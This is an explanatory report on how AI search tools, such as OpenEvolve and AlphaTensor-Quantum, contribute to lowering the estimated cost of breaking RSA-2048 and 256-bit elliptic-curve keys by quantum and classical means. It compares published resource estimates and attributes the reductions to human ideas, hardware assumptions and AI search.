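# AI-Assisted Optimisation of Attacks on RSA and Elliptic-Curve Cryptography

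## What breaking RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography costs, and which parts can be optimised

RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography are the two best-known kinds of public-key cryptography. Each user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to that user or check their signatures, and a private key, which the user needs to decrypt and sign. The two keys are mathematically related, and an attacker who could compute the private key from the public one could read the user's messages and forge their signatures. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) lists web traffic, software updates, encrypted messaging, electronic passports and cryptocurrencies among the uses of elliptic curves alone.

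To reduce the resources needed to attack RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, AI tools now search for smaller quantum circuits, tune the error correction that quantum computers depend on, and write and adjust the software that factors large numbers on ordinary computers. Whether this brings a practical attack closer depends on how many resources an attack needs and how far optimisation can reduce them.

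### The two problems

An RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two large secret primes. Multiplying the primes is easy. Recovering them from N is called factoring, and anyone who does it can compute the private key. N is commonly 2048 bits long, or 617 decimal digits.

An elliptic curve here is the set of solutions (x, y) of an equation such as y² = x³ + 7, where x and y are whole numbers modulo a large prime. This equation defines secp256k1, the 256-bit curve used for Bitcoin and Ethereum signatures. The web mostly uses another 256-bit curve, P-256. A fixed rule, called point addition, combines two points of the curve into a third. The private key is a whole number d, and the public key is the point Q = dG, the sum of d copies of a standard point G. Computing Q from d takes a few hundred additions by repeated doubling. The problem of recovering d from Q is called the discrete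 logarithm problem.

The best general attacks on curves are slower than those on RSA, so curve keys can be shorter. Breaking a 256-bit curve takes a classical attacker about 2^128 steps, and *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm* (Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues, 2020) puts the RSA key of equal strength at about 3072 bits. The shorter key is a drawback against a quantum computer, because a smaller machine can break it.

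### The quantum route

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit, and a register of qubits can hold a superposition of all the numbers that would fit in it. In 1994 Peter Shor found a way to use this to factor a number N. His method picks a random number g, whose powers modulo N repeat after some period r. Finding r is the only step that requires a quantum computer. The machine computes g^e modulo N for a superposition of all exponents e at once, then applies a quantum Fourier transform, which concentrates the probability on readings close to multiples of 1/r. Ordinary arithmetic recovers r from the reading.

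*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi et al., 2026) works through a toy example with N = 77 and g = 18. The powers of 18 modulo 77 return to 1 after 30 steps, so the period r is 30. Raising 18 to half the period, 18^15, gives 43 modulo 77. Subtracting and adding 1 gives 42 and 44, whose greatest common divisors with 77 are the factors 7 and 11. The choice g = 15 would fail because its period, 5, is odd, and a new g would have to be drawn. At least half of all choices of g work.

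For elliptic curves, the quantum computer computes aG + bQ over a superposition of pairs (a, b). Since Q = dG, the result stays the same whenever a decreases by d and b increases by 1. The Fourier transform picks out this repetition, and d can be calculated from it.

The logical resources for such a computation are measured in logical qubits, which behave as if they were free of errors, and Toffoli gates, which flip one bit if two others are both 1. Toffoli gates are demanding because an error-corrected machine has to prepare special resource states ("magic states") for each one, in regions of the chip known as factories. The method in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) needs about 3n logical qubits and 0.3n³ Toffoli gates for an n-bit number, so doubling the key length multiplies the number of gates by about eight. Because this growth is polynomial,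 longer RSA keys offer little protection against the attack.

On elliptic curves, nearly all the gates go into point additions. Designers process the exponent in windows of w bits rather than one bit at a time, using each window to look up one of 2^w precomputed points and then adding that point. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses as its baseline a design by Häner and colleagues with 16-bit windows. The design makes 28 additions of about 1.2 million Toffoli gates each, and these additions and their lookups account for 99.3% of its 39 million Toffoli gates. The window size is a typical tunable setting. On the same figures, 8-bit windows would roughly double the number of additions and bring the total to about 70 million, while 20-bit windows would push it past 90 million because the lookup tables would be so large.

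**Error correction.** Physical qubits fail far too often for computations of this length, so each logical qubit has to be spread over many of them. The standard scheme is the surface code, a square patch of d × d data qubits interleaved with d² − 1 qubits that check them, where d is the code distance. A classical program, the decoder, reads the checks in every cycle and infers which errors have occurred. Two rules of thumb cover most cost estimates, and Litinski (2018), in *A Game of Surface Codes*, uses both:

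- the logical error rate per cycle is about 0.1 × (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2), where p is the physical error rate and p_th is a threshold of about 1%;
- a logical qubit takes about 2d² physical qubits.

The error-correction threshold depends on the noise model and the decoder, and *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) gives a range of 0.7% to 1.1%. At a physical error rate p of 0.1%, increasing the code distance d by two cuts the logical error rate tenfold, and a distance of 27 reduces it to 10^-15 per cycle.

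A target of that order is what RSA-2048 calls for. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, follows the cost all the way down. His circuit has about 1,400 logical qubits. Factoring one number takes about nine runs of it and 6.5 billion Toffoli gates in all, or roughly 0.7 billion per run. Counting work areas, the machine has to protect up to 1,600 logical qubits for the 12 hours of a run at a million cycles per second, which gives an error some 7 × 10^13 opportunities. At 10^-15 per opportunity, 93% of runs finish clean. His own projections put the necessary distance at 25, slightly better than the rule of thumb, and the machine divides up like this:

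| Region | Logical qubits | Physical qubits for each | Physical qubits in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense storage for idle qubits | 1,280 | 430 | 550,400 |
| Registers in active use | 131 | 1,352 | 177,112 |
| Factories and workspace | 126 | 1,352 | 170,352 |

Gidney rounds the total of about 898,000 qubits up to a million. The nine or so runs together take about five days. Later estimates are lower, though some assume different hardware.

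Under the two rules, cutting the number of logical qubits shrinks the machine more than cutting the Toffoli count. A tenfold cut in the Toffoli count would make the run about ten times shorter and let it tolerate a logical error rate ten times higher, but that lowers the distance only from 27 to 25, which saves 14% of the physical qubits. Halving the number of logical qubits would save about half of them. Guang and colleagues therefore judge a run by the product of the Toffoli count and the number of logical qubits, which sets its error budget.

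All of this depends on the assumed physical error rate. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024) reports that, on a real chip, the logical error rate fell by a factor of 2.14, not ten, each time the code distance increased by two. The largest code, with distance 7 and 101 physical qubits, had a logical error rate of 0.143% per cycle. If the same ratio held indefinitely, reaching an error rate of 10^-15 per cycle would require a distance of about 80 and some 13,000 physical qubits per logical qubit.

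Surface-code patches interact by lattice surgery, in which the machine merges two patches along a shared boundary, holds them together for d cycles and splits them again (*Flow-Based Lattice Surgery Optimization with Runtime T Gate Scheduling*, 2026). Patches that are not neighbours need a free corridor between them, and if two operations need the same corridor, one has to wait. In Gidney's layout, the six factories fill 72 of the 126 patches in the bottom row of the table, and the other 54 are workspace. Pappalardo and colleagues warn that the common method of multiplying the number of logical qubits by an average number of physical qubits does not properly account for the space and time all this takes.

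The speed of the classical electronics can matter as much as the gate count. For secp256k1, Babbush and colleagues assume that the control system takes 10 microseconds to react to a measurement and that each Toffoli gate takes 50% longer than that. Their 70 million Toffoli gates then take 18 minutes on fewer than half a million physical qubits. The decoder in Google's 2024 experiment had an average latency of 63 microseconds at distance 5. If the control system took that long to react, the same computation would take nearly two hours, which is too slow to attack a Bitcoin transaction before it is confirmed but fast enough to break a key that has been public for years.

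### The classical route

The toy case above also shows how to factor a number without a quantum computer. 43² and 1² are equal modulo 77, although 43 is neither 1 nor −1 modulo 77, and such a pair of squares can be used to find the factors. The number field sieve, the fastest published classical method for large general numbers, finds such a pair in four main stages, without computing a period.

- *Polynomial selection* looks for two polynomials with a common root modulo N. A good pair keeps the numbers in the next stage small.
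- *Sieving* searches an enormous range of integer pairs (a, b) for those where two numbers, one derived from each polynomial, both split entirely into small primes. Each hit is called a relation.
- *Linear algebra* finds a set of relations in which every prime occurs an even number of times, so that their product is a square on both sides. A filtering step first shrinks the data.
- *Square root* extracts the two roots, and a greatest common divisor yields the factors.

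When Boudot and colleagues factored RSA-240, a 795-bit challenge number, polynomial selection took 76 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year), sieving took 794 and linear algebra took 83. The square roots took hours. Sieving produced 8.9 billion relations, and the matrix for the linear algebra had 282 million rows.

Dozens of interacting settings govern these stages. For example, allowing larger primes in a relation makes relations easier to find but harder to combine, so reducing the sieving time can enlarge the matrix. Thomé (2024), in *Large-scale computational records for public-key cryptography*, compares the software to an airliner, with many controls that achieve little when toggled at random. His group chose its settings by simulation. They sieved a small sample, generated fake relations with the same statistics, and filtered those to predict the matrix size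 before committing core-years to the full computation.

For a number N, the running time grows roughly as

exp(1.923 (ln N)^(1/3) (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

This is slower than exponential growth and much faster than polynomial growth. The full formula has a correction term, 1 + o(1), in the exponent, which approaches 1 only as N goes to infinity. Boudot and colleagues note that this term absorbs any speed-up that is polynomial in the length of the number, so making a program ten times faster does not change the formula. Thomé does not trust extrapolations beyond 1024 bits. Taken at face value despite that warning, the formula implies that a 2048-bit number is about 600 billion times as hard to factor as RSA-240.

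No method like the sieve is known for well-chosen elliptic curves. The benchmark is Pollard's rho method, which *Brace for impact* (Dallaire-Demers, Doyle and Foo, 2025) describes. It takes a pseudo-random walk through points of the form aG + bQ and keeps track of a and b. When the walk reaches the same point with two different pairs (a, b), equating the two expressions gives d after one division. With n points in the group, this takes about √(πn/2) steps on average, or √(πn/4) if one treats each point and its mirror image as the same. The smaller figure is about 3 × 10^38 steps for a 256-bit curve, and every two bits added to the key double the work. The method has far fewer settings than the sieve, so optimisation is mostly limited to the time per step and the number of processors.

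### Where automated search can enter

AI can work on these costs in five places.

| Part of the attack | What a search changes | How it scores a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit compilation | The gates that carry out a step such as point addition | Counts of qubits and Toffoli gates, with a test for correct output |
| Routing | Where logical qubits sit, and when they move or merge | Area and number of time steps |
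| Error-correction tuning | Codes, decoders and control settings | Logical error rate, in simulation or on a chip |
| Parameter search | Window sizes, sieving bounds, choice of polynomials | A cost formula or a short trial run |
| Code optimisation | The attack software, with its output unchanged | Running time on fixed hardware |

These parts suit automated search because a computer can score a candidate for each one without anyone carrying out the attack. An AI agent can propose a change, check the score, keep the change if the score improves, and repeat, without having to understand why the change works.

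Circuit compilation is the easiest part to score unambiguously. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open competition to shrink the point-addition circuit for secp256k1. The competition allows only gates whose effect on a test input a classical computer can simulate efficiently. Qubits and gates can then be counted directly. The checker runs every circuit on 9,024 inputs and confirms that the sum is right, that all scratch qubits return to zero and that no stray quantum phase remains. This sampling does not prove that a circuit is correct on all inputs, but Shor's algorithm still works if the addition circuit fails on a small fraction of them. The score does not account for circuit depth, routing or error correction.

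Other scores are rougher. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* reports 100,000 simulated runs for each setting of its surface-code tests, which is enough to measure an error rate of one in a thousand but far too few to measure one of 10^-15. Figures for the low rates that an attack requires are therefore extrapolated. Polynomial selection relies on a quick estimate of how many relations a pair of polynomials will yield, and this estimate can rank pairs wrongly. In the discrete-logarithm computation that Boudot and colleagues ran alongside RSA-240, the pair with the highest estimate found 10% fewer relations than the pair they eventually used.

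Automated search also predates its use with AI. Gidney set the parameters of his 2025 circuit with a grid scan over six quantities, which had about 900,000 combinations before he discarded the infeasible ones. Any programmer can write a loop to run such a scan, so it is the baseline for an AI system that tunes the same six quantities.

### What an improvement is worth

Tuning mostly reduces the resources an attack needs by a constant factor, without changing how they grow with key size. Two examples, both the work of people, show that such savings can be large. Fowler and Gidney (2018), in *Low overhead quantum computation using lattice surgery*, cut the overhead of storing logical qubits more than fourfold, and that of preparing magic states nearly fivefold, by replacing an older way of laying out surface-code computations. On the classical side, Thomé estimates that better methods and parameters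 made his group's 2019 discrete-logarithm record about three times faster than the 2016 one on identical hardware.

The work Shor's algorithm needs grows roughly with the cube of the key size, while the work for the number field sieve grows far faster. Tuning the sieve cannot bring its growth down to that rate, which would take a new mathematical idea. Thomé thinks such an idea cannot be ruled out for classical factoring, and suspects that the strange formula above does not reflect the true difficulty of the problem.

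Better hardware makes the same attack easier to run. The record for breaking secp256k1 keys known to lie in a limited interval rose from 114 bits in 2020 to 129 bits by 2025, which takes about 180 times as much work. Dallaire-Demers and colleagues attribute the rise to graphics processors, which are plentiful because of the demand for AI. On a quantum computer, Litinski's example computation needs 306,000 physical qubits at an error rate of 0.1% and 55,400 at 0.01%.

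Constant-factor tuning seems to matter much more for the quantum attack than for the classical ones, even though the classical attacks are the ones anybody can run today. A thousandfold speed-up of Pollard's rho would reduce the work for a 256-bit curve from 2^128 steps to about 2^118, which is still infeasible. A thousandfold speed-up of the sieve would leave RSA-2048 hundreds of millions of times harder than RSA-240. The quantum attack already runs in polynomial time and is limited by the size and quality of the machine, so a tenfold improvement there could plausibly bring the first attack forward by years.

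Anyone claiming that AI has brought an attack closer has to answer three questions. How large is the gain, and over what baseline? How much of it is due to AI, as opposed to people, ordinary scripts, faster hardware or new mathematics? And does it reduce the work of a whole attack on a key size in use, such as 2048-bit RSA or a 256-bit curve? The answer to the third often depends on which part of the attack improved. Reducing the computation in each point addition reduces the total needed to break a curve by almost the same proportion, because additions are nearly all of that total. Polynomial selection was 8% of the work on RSA-240, so speeding up that stage could have saved at most 8%, unless the search also found better polynomials and so shortened the sieving.

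## Estimates of the quantum computer needed, and how much of their fall is due to AI

A resource estimate is a calculation of how many physical qubits a quantum computer would need to break a given key, and how long it would take. The people who make one design a circuit, count its logical qubits and Toffoli gates, and convert these into physical qubits and hours. No machine of the required size exists, so they have to assume its properties. Four assumptions matter most:

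- *Error rate.* The more often physical qubits fail, the more of them each logical qubit needs.
- *Cycle time.* This is how long one round of error-correction checks takes. Estimators usually assume a microsecond for superconducting chips and a millisecond for atoms.
- *Connectivity.* On a typical superconducting chip, qubits interact only with their neighbours. A machine made of atoms can bring any two together.
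- *Code.* The most compact codes link distant qubits, so the choice of code depends on the connectivity.

A more optimistic assumption about the hardware lowers the estimated size of the machine even if nobody has improved the attack. In *AI Helped Spark a Quantum Breakthrough. The World 'Is Not Prepared'* (Ostrovsky, 2026), Jeff Thompson, a Princeton physicist who runs an atomic-computing company, says that reducing the size is "very easy" if one just assumes better qubits.

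Published estimates of the physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048 have fallen from 20 million in 2019 to about 23,000 in October 2026. The estimates by Gidney and Ekerå, by Gidney alone, and by Babbush and colleagues all assume a superconducting chip whose qubits interact only with their neighbours. In February 2026 Webster and colleagues replaced the surface code with denser error-correcting codes. In March 2026 Cain, Xu and colleagues designed a machine that uses atoms as qubits, in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*. The October estimate, by Pappalardo and colleagues, is for cat qubits, a kind of superconducting qubit that suppresses one type of error by itself.

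| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Run time | Error rate | Cycle time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | 0.1% | 1 µs | Chip, neighbours only |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | 0.9 million | 5 days | 0.1% | 1 µs | Chip, neighbours only |
| Webster and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | 98,000 | 1 month | 0.1% | 1 µs | Some longer links |
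| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | secp256k1 | Under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | 0.1% | 1 µs | Chip, neighbours only |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit curve | 11,961 | 264 days | 0.07% | 1 ms | Movable atoms |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit curve | 26,000 | 10 days | About 0.1% | 1 ms | Movable atoms |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | 102,000 | 97 days | About 0.1% | 1 ms | Movable atoms |
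| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 0.05% phase flips, no bit flips | 1 µs | Cat qubits |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | secp256k1 | At most 30,000 | 1 hour | 0.05% phase flips, no bit flips | 1 µs | Cat qubits |

### From 20 million qubits to one million

The 2019 estimate was already a large improvement. Gidney and Ekerå put the product of qubits and time at about a hundredth of comparable earlier figures. Their formulas give some 6,200 logical qubits and 2.6 billion Toffoli gates for a 2048-bit number. In 2025 Gidney kept the same hardware assumptions, so the drop to 0.9 million qubits comes entirely from better design. He combined three ideas:

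- *Arithmetic on small numbers.* Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher had found that the computer never needs to hold the full 2048-bit value of g^e modulo N. It can work modulo many small primes in turn and accumulate an approximate result. The largest adder in Gidney's circuit handles only 33 bits.
- *Denser storage.* Most logical qubits sit idle most of the time. Extra checks that span several surface-code patches shrink each stored patch to about a third of the usual size. On his figures this saves about 1.2 million qubits.
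- *Cheaper magic states.* Older designs distil one good magic state from many poor ones in a large factory. The newer method, cultivation, grows a state inside one small patch, checks it along the way and discards failures.

Together these cut the number of physical qubits 22-fold. The number of logical qubits fell by a factor of 4.4, to about 1,400, and the number of physical qubits per logical qubit, including factories and workspace, fell by a factor of five.

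Much of this reduction in qubits comes from running the computation for longer. Twenty million qubits for eight hours is 6.7 million qubit-days, while 0.9 million qubits for five days is 4.5 million. The trade is still worthwhile because a builder who cannot make 20 million qubits can wait five days. Gidney set the circuit's parameters with a grid scan and reports no use of AI.

### Google's estimate for elliptic curves

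Babbush and colleagues, mostly at Google, published their estimate for secp256k1 on 30 March 2026. They describe two circuits. One uses 70 million Toffoli gates and at most 1,450 logical qubits, and runs in 18 minutes. The other needs at most 1,200 logical qubits but up to 90 million Toffoli gates, so it takes about 23 minutes. They assume the same kind of chip as Gidney did for RSA-2048, so when they compare their estimate with earlier work on curves, they are mainly comparing circuits.

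Quanta Magazine's *New Advances Bring the Era of Quantum Computers Closer Than Ever* (2026) reports that the new procedure is at least ten times as efficient as earlier ones. Aaronson's *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* likewise attributes the result to a more efficient implementation of Shor's algorithm. The Google team withheld the circuit and published only a cryptographic proof that it exists, so readers cannot tell from the paper how much each idea contributed to the gain, or whether AI supplied any of the ideas.

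### Denser codes and movable atoms

Further large savings came from replacing the surface code with quantum low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes. In these codes each check still involves only a few qubits, but the qubits can be far apart, and one block can store hundreds of logical qubits. Webster and colleagues used such codes to reduce the estimate for breaking RSA-2048 to below 100,000 physical qubits. In *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, Aaronson called the work serious and the claim entirely plausible, though he had not verified the details.

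Cain and colleagues took the idea further with neutral atoms, which lasers can hold in place and move around the machine. All nine authors own shares in Oratomic, a company founded to build such computers, and work there, six full-time and three part-time. They include John Preskill, a Caltech physicist who has worked on quantum error correction for decades. Oratomic (2026) announced its launch on 31 March, the date of the paper, and aims to have a useful machine by the end of the decade.

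The design keeps all its logical qubits in one memory block. For each part of the computation, the machine teleports a few of them into a small processor, applies Toffoli gates there using magic states from a third zone, and teleports the results back. A fourth zone holds helper qubits for the joint measurements that carry out these steps.

| Zone | Most compact design | Balanced design |
|---|---|---|
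| Memory | 5,913 | 5,913 |
| Processor | 367 | 1,609 |
| Magic states | 2,565 | 2,565 |
| Helper qubits | 894 | 1,874 |
| Total physical qubits | 9,739 | 11,961 |
| Run time for a 256-bit curve | Under 3 years | 264 days |

The memory stores 1,224 logical qubits and uses fewer than five physical qubits for each. A surface-code patch of the same nominal distance, 20, uses about 800 physical qubits to store one logical qubit.

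The run times are long because these two designs execute Toffoli gates one after another. In the balanced design, each gate takes an average of 19 joint measurements of about 13 milliseconds each, so 90 million gates take 264 days. The compact processor holds only ten logical qubits and needs 72 measurements per gate. Table lookups take up about three quarters of its run time, although they contain only a tenth of the gates, because the processor must repeat each lookup to produce all 256 output bits, seven at a time.

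The balanced design uses 42 times fewer qubits than Google's machine to run the same 90-million-gate circuit, but each gate takes 17 times as many cycles and each cycle lasts 1,000 times as long. The number of qubits multiplied by the number of cycles is only about 2.5 times smaller.

Cain and colleagues sketch larger machines that would shorten the run by executing many Toffoli gates in parallel. Breaking a 256-bit curve would take 52 days with 19,000 qubits and 10 days with 26,000. Breaking RSA-2048 would take 97 days with 102,000 qubits. Cain and colleagues call these figures preliminary. The designs rely on codes from a paper still in preparation and on large numbers of simultaneous measurements. Earlier work had simulated about ten such measurements at once.

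### What the language model searched

Cain and colleagues mention AI in two places, both in the appendices. An "LLM-assisted heuristic computer search" produced the three memory codes they study and the larger of the two processor codes, and a search of the same kind designed the decoder. They do not name the search tool, but Hsin-Yuan (Robert) Huang, the author who ran the search, told Ostrovsky it was OpenEvolve. This open-source tool has a language model such as Gemini or Claude propose changes to a program and builds on the versions that score best.

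The codes belong to a family, called lifted-product codes, that people had already devised. A small table of whole numbers defines each code. The memory codes use tables with three rows and seven columns, where each number specifies how far to shift a line of ℓ atoms. Such a table gives

- (3² + 7²)ℓ = 58ℓ data qubits, and
- at least (7 − 3)²ℓ = 16ℓ logical qubits.

The ratio is at least 27.6% whatever numbers the table contains, so the density that makes the machine small comes from the code family and the shape of the table. The numbers determine how well the code resists errors. For the 1,224-qubit memory, ℓ is 75 and there are 75^21 (about 10^39) possible tables, so finding a good one requires a search. According to Quanta Magazine, Qian Xu picked out a promising recipe, and Huang and his students then gave a language model a mathematical description of the codes and had it look for better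 ones.

The results look good for this family of codes. No code built from a three-row table can have a distance above 24, and the largest memory code appears to reach that limit. The distances are estimates from at least 25,000 random trials for each of the two error types, which searched for small undetectable errors. These trials show that a code's distance is no larger than the stated figure, but it could be smaller if they missed a smaller error.

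The decoder is also built from human work. It runs five copies of a published decoding algorithm, each with slightly different settings (one assumes error probabilities 20% lower than nominal, another 20% higher), and picks the most plausible of the five corrections.

Cain and colleagues have not yet published how their search scored its candidates, and leave the details to the paper in preparation. *Large-Language-Model Discovery of Quantum LDPC Codes through Structured Concept Evolution* (Liu and Marquardt, 2026) scores smaller codes of a similar kind either by kd²/n, for k logical qubits, distance d and n data qubits, or by the logical error rate in a simulation of the whole checking circuit. Optimising the simulated error rate usually gave more reliable codes, even when their distances were smaller. The largest memory code of Cain and colleagues has a kd²/n of 161, so surface codes with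 the same distance would need 161 times as many data qubits.

### How much the search saved

Huang told Ostrovsky that the team's key algorithms initially performed "about 1,000 times worse", and that without AI the team would probably have tried a few ideas and given up. He did not say which measure of performance he meant. If it was the logical error rate, the search reduced that rate about as much as halving the physical error rate would, because the fitted failure rate of the 1,224-qubit memory scales with the tenth power of the physical error rate, and 2^10 is about 1,000.

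In the same article Preskill said, "I'm surprised by how much we were able to reduce the qubit count". He was referring to the total reduction, which depends on the code family, the layout and Google's circuit as well as the AI's work. He said people were the main drivers of the research, asking the right questions and guiding the AI towards useful answers. Huang and his colleagues also spent months verifying what the AI had derived.

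The paper's figures give a rough limit on the saving in qubits. The compact processor uses a code that other researchers had published, which has distance 18 and encodes ten logical qubits in a block of 367 physical ones. A memory made of 120 such blocks would take about 44,000 qubits and bring the balanced design to 50,000. The new memory code reduces that total by a factor of about four, and part of the reduction is due to the people who invented the code family and chose the shape of the table.

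Cain and colleagues report no run without a language model, so their paper does not show how much of the remainder a plain search would have found. Evidence from other studies is mixed. With the same number of search steps, the best language model that Liu and Marquardt tried beat every run of random mutation and hill climbing, though only on codes with fewer than 600 data qubits. *Evolving Decoding Algorithms for Quantum Error Correction* (Dueñez, Hernandez Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reports competitive decoders found by evolutionary search without a language model.

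### The dispute over the run times

A commenter on SciRate, a site where researchers discuss preprints, objected that the work "lacks a self-consistent and transparent accounting of resources" and accused it of hype. Critics also pointed out that breaking RSA-2048 would take 117 years on the most compact machine. Readers quoted the exchange in the discussion thread *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10k reconfigurable atomic qubits* (ipnon, 2026).

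Four of the authors replied that their main target was 256-bit curves and that the 117-year figure came from one extreme of a range of options they had set out clearly. They said they had reported qubits and run time together for every design and had never combined one design's qubit count with another's run time.

The reply seems right about the pairing of figures. Each run time follows from the gate count and the time per gate in the same design, and the 117 years is 6.5 billion Toffoli gates at a little over half a second each. But the title mentions 10,000 qubits without the years of run time that go with them. By the same arithmetic, even the balanced design would take about 27 years to break RSA-2048.

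The complaint about accounting has more force in other places:

- The authors use Google's gate counts without the secret circuit, so they had to assume from older designs that lookups contain 10% of the gates. If the true share were 20%, the compact machine would need more than four years for a curve instead of under three.
- For a 90% chance of success, the 11,961-qubit design needs a physical error rate of 0.07%. At 0.093% it needs a larger memory, which raises the total to 13,255 qubits.
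- The memory's failure rates, around 10^-10 or less per cycle, are extrapolations from simulations at higher physical error rates. Of the joint measurements on a processor, the authors simulated the error rate only for the smaller one.
- The totals include only half of the check qubits, on the plan that the machine will measure the two kinds of checks in turn. They leave out the reservoir of spare atoms.

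Outside physicists mostly questioned the hardware. Mikhail Lukin of Harvard, a founder of the atomic-computing company QuEra, told Quanta Magazine that the projections broadly matched earlier estimates by his group and others. Thompson called the assumed speed of operations aggressive. Cain and colleagues note that recent experiments took several milliseconds per cycle, against the one millisecond they assume. Mark Saffman, chief scientist for quantum information at another atomic-computing company, Infleqtion, asked to see a million rounds of error correction on 100 or 1,000 qubits. The ten-day attack would take 860 million rounds on 26,000 qubits. All three critics have companies in this field, but the gap they point to is clear from the paper's own figures.

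### Cat qubits

The lowest estimate for RSA-2048 with a run time of days depends on the unusual assumption that one type of error, the bit flip, is rare enough to ignore. Ordinary qubits suffer both bit flips, which swap 0 and 1, and phase flips, which disturb a superposition. A cat qubit stores its state in photons held in an oscillator. Adding photons makes bit flips exponentially rarer, while phase flips increase only in proportion to the number of photons. If bit flips can be ignored, the error-correcting code has to correct only phase flips and can be much smaller.

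Pappalardo and colleagues, most of them at the French company Alice & Bob, assume an average of about 100 years between bit flips. With one every hour, breaking RSA-2048 would require an extra layer of error correction and twice as many qubits, about 45,000. *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days* (UA.News) reports that the company measured 44 minutes between bit flips, for a single qubit with 11 photons. The 45,000 figure therefore seems the better estimate of how many known cat qubits would be needed, assuming that many could be built.

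Better design has also helped lower these estimates. In 2023 the company estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 350,000 cat qubits. For a 256-bit curve, an earlier study estimated 126,133 cat qubits and nine hours, while the new one estimates at most 30,000 and one hour. Pappalardo and colleagues adapted the adder from Gidney's 2025 circuit and worked out layouts and schedules down to individual physical qubits.

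### Dividing up the reduction

The table attributes the main reductions to their sources as far as the papers allow. Its rows involve different keys and machines, so the reductions cannot be multiplied together.

| Reduction | Factor | Human ideas | Hardware assumptions | AI search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048, 20 million to 0.9 million | 22 | All three design changes | Unchanged | None reported |
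| RSA-2048, 0.9 million to 98,000 | 9 | LDPC codes | Longer links between qubits | None reported |
| RSA-2048, 0.9 million to 22,593 | 40 | Circuits, codes and layout for cat qubits | Almost no bit flips, which accounts for a factor of 2 | None reported |
| 256-bit curve, 500,000 to 11,961 | 42 | Code family, layout, slower execution | Movable atoms, lower error rate | Table entries and decoder, part of a factor of about 4 |

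The fall in the RSA-2048 estimate from 20 million qubits to 23,000 therefore does not depend on any reported AI search. The work of Cain and colleagues matters for RSA mainly if the hardware is slow. At a cycle time of one millisecond, the design by Webster and colleagues would need 1.1 million qubits and a year, while the atomic machine described by Cain and colleagues would need 102,000 qubits and 97 days. The codes for the atomic machine are among those not yet published.

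The savings due to human ideas are also hard to separate from those due to hardware. LDPC codes are a mathematical idea, but they save nothing on a chip whose qubits can interact only with their neighbours. Movable atoms would save far less with the surface code, so the saving cannot be assigned to the codes or the atoms alone. Zhou and colleagues, who combined movable atoms with surface codes, estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 19 million qubits and about a week.

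An entry of "none reported" also does not show that no AI was used. Ostrovsky saw a draft of the atomic paper that did not mention AI, and the published version mentions it in two sentences in the appendices. Other teams could have used language models without saying so. For the atomic machine, the missing evidence of how much the language model added would be fairly easy to produce by running an ordinary search over the same tables, with the same computing time and the same score.

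## Tests of AI tools that compile and route quantum circuits

Researchers usually test AI tools for circuit compilation on small arithmetic benchmark circuits, such as adders and multipliers. An attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve needs a far larger circuit, so a good benchmark result matters for such attacks only if the improvement carries over to that size.

### How AlphaTensor-Quantum works

The best-known of these tools is AlphaTensor-Quantum, from Google DeepMind and the quantum-computing company Quantinuum. Ruiz, Laakkonen and colleagues introduced it in *Quantum Circuit Optimization with AlphaTensor* (2024), and a journal version followed in March 2025. It reduces the number of T gates in a circuit. A T gate turns the phase of a qubit by an eighth of a full turn if the qubit is 1. Two T gates on the same quantity combine into a quarter turn. This is a Clifford gate, a type that an error-corrected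 machine can perform with few resources, so the pair no longer adds to the T-gate count.

The method has four steps.

1. *Isolate the T gates.* The compiler separates the circuit into Clifford gates and a part made only of T gates and CNOT gates (a CNOT flips one bit if another is 1). Hadamard gates, which create superpositions, do not fit this form. The compiler replaces each Hadamard gate that lies between T gates with an extra qubit, a measurement and some Clifford gates.
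2. *Describe each T gate by a string of bits.* CNOT gates can load the parity of several qubits onto one wire, and a T gate there acts on that parity. A vector u, with one bit for each of the N qubits, records which of them are in the parity.
3. *Build the tensor.* This is an N × N × N table of bits. Entry (i, j, k) is 1 if an odd number of the vectors include all of the qubits i, j and k. In symbols, the tensor is the sum of u ⊗ u ⊗ u over all the T gates, modulo 2. Two circuits with the same tensor perform the same computation up to Clifford gates, so any shorter sum that gives the same tensor is a cheaper circuit.
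4. *Search for a shorter sum.* The search is a game for one player. On each move the agent chooses a vector u, and the program subtracts u ⊗ u ⊗ u from the tensor. Every move costs a point, and the game ends when the table contains only zeros. The moves played are the T gates of the new circuit.

The largest circuits had 72 qubits, which gives 2^72 possible moves at every turn. A neural network therefore proposes promising moves, and a tree search simulates 800 continuations before each move. Ruiz and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning on the target circuits and on 5 million random tensors that they had built from known decompositions. An average experiment used 3,600 of Google's AI processors just to play the games.

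The agent can also use gadgets, which build a gate with fewer T gates by adding a spare qubit and a measurement. A Toffoli gate needs seven T gates without a gadget and four with one. Ruiz and colleagues count it as two, because one magic state that supplies a Toffoli gate can be converted into two that supply T gates. In the game, the seventh move of a Toffoli pattern adds four points instead of subtracting one, so the seven moves together subtract two.

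### A decomposition by hand

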